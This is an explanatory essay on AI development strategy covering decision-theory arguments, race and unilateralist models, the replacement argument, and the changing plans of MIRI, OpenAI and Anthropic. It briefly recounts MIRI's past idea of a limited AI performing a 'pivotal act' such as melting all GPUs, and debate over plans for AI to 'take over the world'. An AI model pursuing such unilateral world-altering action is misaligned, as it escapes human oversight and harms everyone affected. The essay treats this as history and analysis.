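- A person who prefers one action for the sake of everyone it could ever affect needs some reason to expect better total consequences from it.
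- If the person's picture of those consequences is coarse enough, there is no such reason.
- For every pair of actions open to people now, the picture probably is that coarse.

So concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times gives people no reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still care about honesty, compassion or their own families.

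The most common reply is that unknown effects should cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old woman crossing the road. DiGiovanni answers that learning about a new effect gives people information about effects they haven't found, which breaks the symmetry. One reader thought this was good news, because people could correct their estimates in the direction of the new information. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions at once.

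Other critics point to track records. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so people's guesses about the long-run future might be slightly better than chance too. DiGiovanni doubts that skill at predicting next year's election carries over to a world with superintelligence. A third objection is that the argument would also apply to choosing a job. People always have incomplete information when they do this, yet few would say they choose blindly. DiGiovanni replies that people understand careers far better, and that their best guesses about careers haven't reversed nearly as often.

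In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, held a competition for the best critique. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Elliott Thornley won with an essay on options that don't rank first under any reasonable set of probabilities. Someone who holds a range of probabilities can still reject those options, so using a range doesn't make every action equally acceptable. Magnus Vinding came joint second for proposing that one action can be better than another to a degree. On that view, if an action is better under nearly every reasonable probability, one exception shouldn't rule out calling it better.

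The judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in the argument.

The argument is strongest against claims about total value across the universe, but few decisions about AI need to rest on such claims. A government that wants to lower the chance of AI killing its citizens within twenty years has a much narrower aim, and it will see some of the results of its actions. As in the publishing example, it may still estimate that an action would help under some reasonable assumptions and harm under others, but it can hope to narrow the range of estimates by finding out more.

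### Finding out before acting

A simple calculation shows what finding out is worth. An action has an equal chance of being worth +2 or −3.

- Acting now: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −3) = −0.5
- Doing nothing: 0
- Learning the truth, then acting only if the result would be good: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) = +1

Without the information, the best choice is to do nothing. Having it raises the expected result by one point, so the information is worth up to one point. A project that looks slightly harmful on average may therefore be well worth studying.

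Real studies can be wrong. If a study is right with probability *p*, acting on a favourable result is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, on average. At 80% accuracy, this is +1. Half of all studies will be favourable, so the study is worth half a point. At 60% accuracy, the study is worth nothing, because acting on a favourable result gains zero on average. A company that runs a weak test and then proceeds as planned has learned nothing useful, even if the test was expensive.

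Waiting can also mean losing the chance to act. Suppose an action is equally likely to have a result of +3 or −2. Acting now is worth +0.5 on average, while learning the result first and acting only if it is +3 is worth +1.5. If the chance to act disappears during the wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 1.5 × (1 − *q*). Acting now is better if *q* is more than two thirds.

Technology makes this problem worse. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.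 Collingridge recommended choices that people could correct cheaply after finding a mistake.

The dilemma implies that the value of waiting depends on how fast people are learning and how fast they are losing control, so it doesn't settle whether to act early or late. If a year of study would show which training methods are safe, and little would change in the meantime, waiting does little harm. If the study needs ten years and developers will have built the technology into armies and power grids in three, waiting for certainty means giving up the chance to steer it.

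### How long to wait for superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how waiting to develop superintelligence could harm people who are already alive. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With the help of superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching would kill everyone with probability *x*, it increases expected lifespan when

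(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

In practice people could launch it later, after more safety work. A simplified version of his model shows how long they should wait. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which people die of other causes, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk from a launch. A little more waiting helps as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths, and the two are equal when

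remaining risk = *m* / (*m* + *r*)

With *m* at 2.5% and *r* at 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20%. If the risk starts at 40%, that takes about seven years. If *r* is 100%, people should wait until the risk is about 2.4%, which takes less than three years. If *r* is only 1%, they should launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Bostrom's fuller model also favours early launches when safety progress is either very fast or very slow, with exceptions at extreme levels of risk.

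All of this depends on whose interests count. Suppose the goal is humanity's survival, and each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. With *r* at 10%, it is best to launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 37 years from a starting risk of 40%. Changing the moral assumption lengthens the best delay from seven years to 37, so it is a crucial consideration. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he left out the perspective that puts existential risk first. His 2003 work showed that, from that perspective, even very long delays could in theory be best.

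The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. For many of the settings Bostrom tried, his more specific recommendation is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. Researchers could study the actual system during the pause, so they should learn faster than they would now. But by Collingridge's reasoning, that would also be one of the hardest times to stop, because customers would be waiting and rivals would be close behind.

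### Ways out that might backfire

Nobody can rule out every crucial consideration, so we can't expect a plan to carry no risk of harm. A fairer test is whether people would notice any harm in time to change course.

One proposal is to look for robust actions, which seem good under every reasonable set of assumptions. Research on controlling AI seems robust, and it was on Bostrom's list of signposts. But it could backfire in the way Wei Dai described, by removing a company's reason to hold back a release. Outsiders could notice this if companies published their reasons for each release. An action is also robust only against the considerations somebody has thought to check.

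Keeping options open means avoiding steps that nobody can reverse. For example, a company can publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) next year if it keeps them private now, but it can't take them back once others have copied them. Some options are expensive to keep open. A country that wants to be able to build advanced AI later has to buy chips and train engineers now. A rival may see this as racing and may speed up in response.

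A pause on training would give safety researchers and governments longer to learn, but it could backfire if chip factories kept running. Computing power would accumulate, and ending the pause could cause the sudden jump that the researchers in the publishing example hoped to avoid. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The harm from accumulated chips would be easy to foresee, since chip production is fairly visible, and a pause that also limited chip production would reduce it.

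The last proposal is to make people and institutions better at deliberating, so that they can find the missing considerations themselves. But better thinking, like the Oxford mailing list, could also speed up dangerous research. Bostrom therefore puts more emphasis on becoming more inclined to use powers well than on gaining new ones. That distinction is hard to maintain with AI tools, because a model that helps a government think through a treaty can also help a developer design its next model. Public forecasts and independent reviews are safer because they mainly help people discover that they were wrong, which does little to help someone who only wants to go faster.

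## Why do people who fear advanced AI build it?

In May 2015, a few months before they helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that came out largely through a lawsuit between the two men.

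Altman was using the replacement argument, that a careful developer should build a dangerous technology because a less careful one otherwise would. Anthropic relies on it too. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the front. They call the company's decision to build AI a "calculated bet".

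### What has to be true for the argument to work

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Being among the leaders lets the company act on that care.
4. By joining, the company doesn't speed up the race or push its rivals to cut corners by enough to cancel the benefit.

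If all four are true, the company lowers the total risk by building advanced AI.

People often defend the claim that AI is coming anyway by saying that no one person makes much difference. Geoffrey Hinton, who developed some of the methods behind today's AI, told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. He guessed in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* that the field might have arrived a week or two later without him. He may well be right about himself, but the delay could have been far longer if everyone who uses this excuse had stopped at once.

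In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that by September he and the leaders of other large AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Even if advanced AI is inevitable, when it arrives may still be partly up to them. A company that brings the date forward by a year leaves safety researchers with a year less to work.

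Good intentions don't establish that a developer acts more carefully than others. PBS reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Critics in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, accuse Anthropic's leaders of quietly retreating from safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation.

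Amodei argues for being at the front because a leader can start a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy has a built-in conflict, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

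Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the rivals' response. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the company. If the company joins, it has a one in four chance of building advanced AI first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. If its rivals don't react, the total risk falls to

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 17.5%

If the rivals cut corners to keep up, and the risk from their systems rises to 24%, the total risk is 20.5%, and the company has made things worse despite being twice as careful as anyone else. The company breaks even if the rivals' risk rises to a little over 23%. If the rivals copy its safety methods instead, and their risk falls to 16%, the total is 14.5%. In this example, the company's effect on its rivals' systems matters more than the safety of its own.

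### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers less careful. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

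The number µ determines how much skill matters. When it is large, the more skilled team usually wins and teams gain little by cutting corners, but when it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by being less careful.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

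Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, rather than watching an equally safe rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. However, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

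*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

No team can then do better by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams compensate by taking fewer precautions. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the risk is again 67% when *e* is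 1.

For fairly small values of µ, the general formulas for the risk of disaster are:

- Nobody knows any capability: 1 − µ/(*en*)
- Each team knows only its own: 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]
- Everyone knows every capability: 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]

The paper has other formulas for larger values. Together they give these results:

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
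|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the risk, and so does a greater role for skill. Adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

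The finding about information concerns what teams know about one another's capability, so it isn't an argument against openness between AI companies in general. An agreement to slow down depends on knowing what precautions rivals are taking, and the model doesn't cover that kind of knowledge. The three authors note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such agreements need.

All the teams in the model dislike disaster equally, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an unusually careful one joins. Suppose a third team of the same average skill joins the two-team race with a 50% risk, and always chooses complete safety. It wins fewer than 4% of races, and the other two respond to the extra competition by lowering their safety levels from 0.50 to about 0.48, so the total risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

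A careful company would do much more good with a long lead. When all capabilities are public, a leader whose advantage is at least *e* can maintain complete safety. This fits Bostrom's 2014 view that a long lead for the front-runner would be a good sign. But a careful company that starts level with its rivals must first gain that lead, and the quickest way may be to take fewer precautions for a while.

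The model leaves out Amodei's main hope, that safety methods spread from one company to the others. It also has a single race with a single winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and can see how their rivals behave. The model is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

### One mistake is enough

The teams in that model take risks knowingly. Developers who care only about the common good can still take too many risks, because any one of them may misjudge a danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the action happens more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

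Suppose *N* developers are each considering a step that is in fact unsafe, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it is about 65%. Random errors are enough for this to happen, even if nobody is greedy or biased.

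Bias can make this worse. If commercial pressure raises each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is 67%. The formula assumes the developers err independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, the chance that anyone goes ahead is only 10%, but then they will all make the mistake together, and none of them will be able to warn the others.

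One of the paper's examples is also an early use of the replacement argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had also underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

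Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence first. If they can't, each could ask how likely they would be to be right if they were the only one in favour. Suppose half of all steps are safe and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time. If one thinks a step is safe and the other four independently think it is not, the chance that it is safe is about 1 in 730. A company that hears a rival call a model too dangerous to release should therefore doubt its own tests, even if the results look fine.

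The main objection to the principle of conformity is that people who ignored the majority have done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis among them, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the principle might not have had good effects overall if everyone had followed it in the past. Pressure to conform, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone. One commenter suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." That seems right for AI, because companies gain money and status by going ahead and a mistake might be irreversible.

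The same arithmetic applies when a pause needs every developer to agree. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good pause, the pause will fail 41% of the time. A developer who says a pause is impossible because somebody would refuse may be right, but that developer may also be one of those refusing.

### Can every company be the careful one?

A comment on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* amounts to a consistency test for the replacement argument. The commenter thought it sensible to keep a company in business if it really would use its power well, but worried that so many people at so many companies believed this of their own employer. If the staff at each of five companies think theirs is the most careful of the five, at least four of the groups are wrong.

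A good reply is that nobody needs to work for the most careful company, only for one that is better than whatever would replace it. If the five companies would cause a catastrophe with probabilities of 5%, 7%, 9%, 14% and 20%, and the next company to enter the market would do so with a probability of 25%, then all five groups of employees are correct that their company is better than the newcomer.

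But when a company leaves, its customers, staff and chips may go to its existing rivals. If they spread evenly among the other four, only the three safest companies are better than their replacement. The world would be safer if either of the other two closed, and safer still if fewer competitors meant less pressure to cut corners. So a company that uses the replacement argument should name who it thinks would replace it, rather than just saying "someone worse".

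Employees also apply this argument to their own jobs. An OpenAI employee commented on the same essay that people there say someone else would do the work if they didn't, and that another company would do it if OpenAI stopped. A company can usually fill a vacancy, but the essay points out that the replacement will probably be less skilled, since the company would otherwise have hired that person already. Leaving therefore delays the work somewhat, and joining a safety team can do some good, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

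### Money, curiosity and disbelief

The replacement argument may be sound, but people may still build AI for other reasons, most obviously money. In September 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that a judge quoted the line in an order that sent Musk's lawsuit to trial. Brockman later testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* describes the notes as open to being read as either private reflection or evidence of premeditated deception. The notes do show that Brockman was thinking about money while the founders were arguing over control of OpenAI, but people can want to be rich and also want AI to go well.

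The OpenAI employee thought that many of the company's senior people no longer cared much about money. They wanted to achieve something great in machine learning, or liked writing code, or enjoyed helping to shape the future. The same employee guessed that the vast majority of staff didn't take extinction from AGI seriously, and that perhaps most didn't really take AGI itself seriously. If so, few of them need the replacement argument to justify their work, because they don't think they are building anything very dangerous. (Which people such a company attracts and keeps is a separate matter.)

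People can stay curious about AI even when they see the danger. Musk once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", but in 2025 he said he was building it because it was happening with or without him and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think cynical explanations of this kind are partly true but overdone, because intelligent people have often failed to see that their own work was dangerous. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley insisted that leaded petrol was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during his alchemy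 experiments. Ronald Fisher, a smoker and a founder of modern statistics, disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and later died of colon cancer.

These stories show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the stories because they ended badly, and don't count the inventors who judged their risks correctly. The Fisher case is also weak. Yudkowsky and Soares say that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers, which implies that smoking causes only about 28% of the cases among those smokers (0.39/1.39).

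Many AI leaders also differ from Midgley in admitting the danger. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with bridge engineers, who aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. They suggest that AI researchers have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers. They have a good parallel in anaesthesia, where the death rate stayed roughly constant for more than two decades, at over a hundred times its later level, probably because anaesthetists thought it was already low.

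They also suspect that some AI leaders accept the arguments for danger without feeling their truth the way a person feels the need to look before crossing a road. They point out that people who were seriously worried in 2015 mostly didn't start AI companies, so the founders were likely to be people who had become comfortable with doing so. All of this is hard to test. The two writers call much of it a guess, and they have spent years arguing that these companies should not exist.

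### How to tell a strategy from an excuse

A developer with selfish motives might still be safer than its replacement, so knowing why people build AI doesn't settle whether they should. Their motives do affect how far outsiders can trust them to change course. Much of what AI companies publicise doesn't reveal these motives, because a company that sincerely believed the replacement argument would hire safety researchers and warn about the risks, and so would one that used the argument as an excuse. Evidence is more useful if it would be likely in one case and unlikely in the other.

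The best question is what the developer would do if all its rivals verifiably stopped. Somebody who builds AI only because others will should want to stop too, and should be working to make that possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who thought both racing and losing were terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordination, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. But Amodei thinks stopping AI altogether is infeasible, and also undesirable because of AI's benefits. He would therefore have a reason to build it even without rivals, so the replacement argument is only part of his case. Askell and Carlsmith come closer to regretting the race, writing that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

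Willingness to lose money is also informative. Karnofsky, whose financial interest in Anthropic comes through his wife, wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He expected the policies he supported to lower the value of the shares he was exposed to, if they affected it at all. This counts in his favour, though supporting a policy that might lose him money is easier than giving the money up. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and outsiders could check that claim case by case. His support for coordinated slowing is weaker evidence, because he expects it to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His commitment to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is stronger evidence, because it applies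 whether or not rivals do the same.

Someone sincere about their strategy should also be able to say in advance what would change their mind. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to look impossible would be more credible if he named a specific test result that would make him stop and let someone outside the company judge it.

The rival that people cite to justify building AI can also change. Altman cited Google. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers now answer worried parents by pointing to China, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. Chinese developers are far stronger than they were in 2015, so the new answer may reflect new facts. It would look more like an excuse if the old rival had stopped being a threat and the company had kept building while it looked for another.

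Private records are especially useful because their writers had less reason to perform for an audience. Altman made the replacement argument in an email before OpenAI existed, two years before Brockman wrote about his first billion, so it is hard to dismiss as something the founders invented later to protect their wealth. But he was writing to Musk, who was rich and feared Google's lead in AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's warning that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won. Altman may have believed what he wrote, but he also had reason to expect that Musk would like it.

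## How have past strategies for AI held up?

In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk proposing a plan, and enough time has passed to see what became of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, have all changed course since they began. Sometimes they changed their minds because of new evidence, such as a failed research programme. At other times somebody had already made the decisive argument when the old plan started, and the organisation could have saved years by accepting it.

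### MIRI's four plans

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI began on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first plan was the opposite of its present one. MIRI wrote in a January 2024 strategy update that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral.

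Yudkowsky then studied how to give such a machine good aims, and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 MIRI was working on what it called the "Friendly AI problem", now better known as alignment. No experiment prompted the change, since nobody had a superintelligence to observe. David Hume had argued in the 18th century that reason alone doesn't supply our aims, so anyone who looked for the objection in 2000 could have found it.

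The second plan was to solve the Friendly AI problem and then build the AI. In a video online by 2011, Yudkowsky summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013 MIRI rewrote its bylaws so that it would build such a system itself only "as necessary", and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI then, hoped this wouldn't be necessary.

People close to MIRI could already see a weakness in the plan. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) includes a prediction that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The speaker added that anyone who put safety first would build something very different. The forecast was good, and it implied that a small, careful team would have to build AGI before anyone else while using a slower method.

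Around 2014 or 2015, Yudkowsky and his colleagues chose a narrower target than Friendly AI, which would have acted across the whole world on its own understanding of what was good. They now aimed for a limited system that would carry out a single large task, a "pivotal act", to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. One example they discussed was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. The change was again based mostly on an argument, namely that a limited system should be easier to make safe.

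MIRI started a new research programme in 2017 and kept much of it confidential. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent two years looking for a better one, and in 2023 it adopted its fourth plan, to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they wouldn't agree yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

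This time there was plenty of new evidence. MIRI's research had failed, and some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. When its chief executive attended a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and might have more influence on AI companies than on governments.

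By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a policy team. MIRI (2025) put its spending that year at about $7.1 million, and its first fundraiser in six years raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. Its researchers had already drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries hold back superintelligence until development can proceed safely. MIRI (2026) still holds that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

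### Was the second plan bad from the start?

People who defend MIRI's attempt to build a Friendly AI usually say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for five reasons:

- The team would have built its own new and disputed answers to deep questions about ethics into the machine.
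- A small team couldn't have found enough of the hidden safety problems to justify launching it.
- Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted that group if they had known about the plan.
- The plan predictably encouraged others to join the race, and it made calls for a pause harder to hear.

Arithmetic supports the second reason. Suppose a design has 20 hidden flaws, any of which would be fatal, and the team has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the team has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finding all 20. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each flaw. Dai points to cryptography, where people have found false assumptions in published security proofs even after thousands of experts had years to check them. MIRI would have been checking work on a harder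 problem, quickly and in secret.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued against Dai in the comments, though he said about a quarter of what he wrote was devil's advocacy. He thinks Dai's last point confuses trying to build a Friendly AI with warning people about AI. Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. But Byrnes doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, and guesses that they expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. Warnings of the kind Dai called for in 2004 may have sped up the race, but they also helped create the field of alignment.

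Byrnes agreed that the other four problems were real but thought nobody could avoid them. Even a large international project would have to make choices about ethics, might miss hidden flaws, and would give somebody enormous power. He understood MIRI's position to be that its plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults doesn't refute that position. Dai's alternative was to delay AI while people used methods such as embryo selection to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent researchers. Byrnes replied that most of today's geniuses don't work on alignment, so more geniuses might just bring both safe and unsafe AI sooner.

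Habryka disputed the history. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered a plan to make technical progress, build up a public field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected to Dai's description of a plan for AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed the wording. Another commenter thought the plan was defensible as long as the team launched nothing until it had a real solution. Dai didn't trust a small team to know when it had one, and said that people often think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

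Byrnes is right that a plan has to be compared with its alternatives, and Dai's alternative is untested. But MIRI could always have done the research without intending to launch anything, and most of Dai's objections don't apply to that option.

Dai also objected well before MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Dai's 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, argued from the history of philosophy that a small team was very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to many different philosophical problems. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay by a former MIRI researcher, reaches the related conclusion that people worried about AI put too much into technical research and too little into "convincing everyone to not build AGI". New evidence persuaded MIRI to change, but the case for doing so was at least 19 years old by then.

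### OpenAI: from donations to shareholders

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders argued that freedom from financial obligations would help them focus on doing good. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

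That forecast was badly wrong. The founders learned that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power, and donations were unlikely to cover the cost. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns.

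The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The foundation's stated purpose is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company repeats this in its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for non-profit control but not its intent.

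The two boards consist of nearly the same people, so a director who has to choose between the mission and the share price can't expect much resistance from the other board. This overlap doesn't prove that directors put investors first, and the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general requires them to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

The cost of computing was new evidence that gave OpenAI a real reason to change its structure. But the founders had already made the main argument against the change when they started the company and explained why they wanted a non-profit.

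OpenAI has neither formally withdrawn nor acted on the promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's stated reason was the danger that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, gives more weight to the benefits of competition. They write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

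OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further on speed, saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If they do, the companies will be trying to avoid the race that the charter was meant to prevent, but by slowing down together, without any of them having to drop out.

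### Anthropic: a promise to pause, and its removal

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says they hoped to lower the risk from the whole industry's models as well as their own. They hoped that rivals would copy Anthropic's methods and practices in a "race to the top", and that its detailed accounts of the risks would help the public oversee AI. He insists the plan was never to race to build safe AI before somebody else built unsafe AI.

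Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 was meant to be one of those good practices. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections, and Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put those protections in place. The basic rule applied whatever rivals did, with an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

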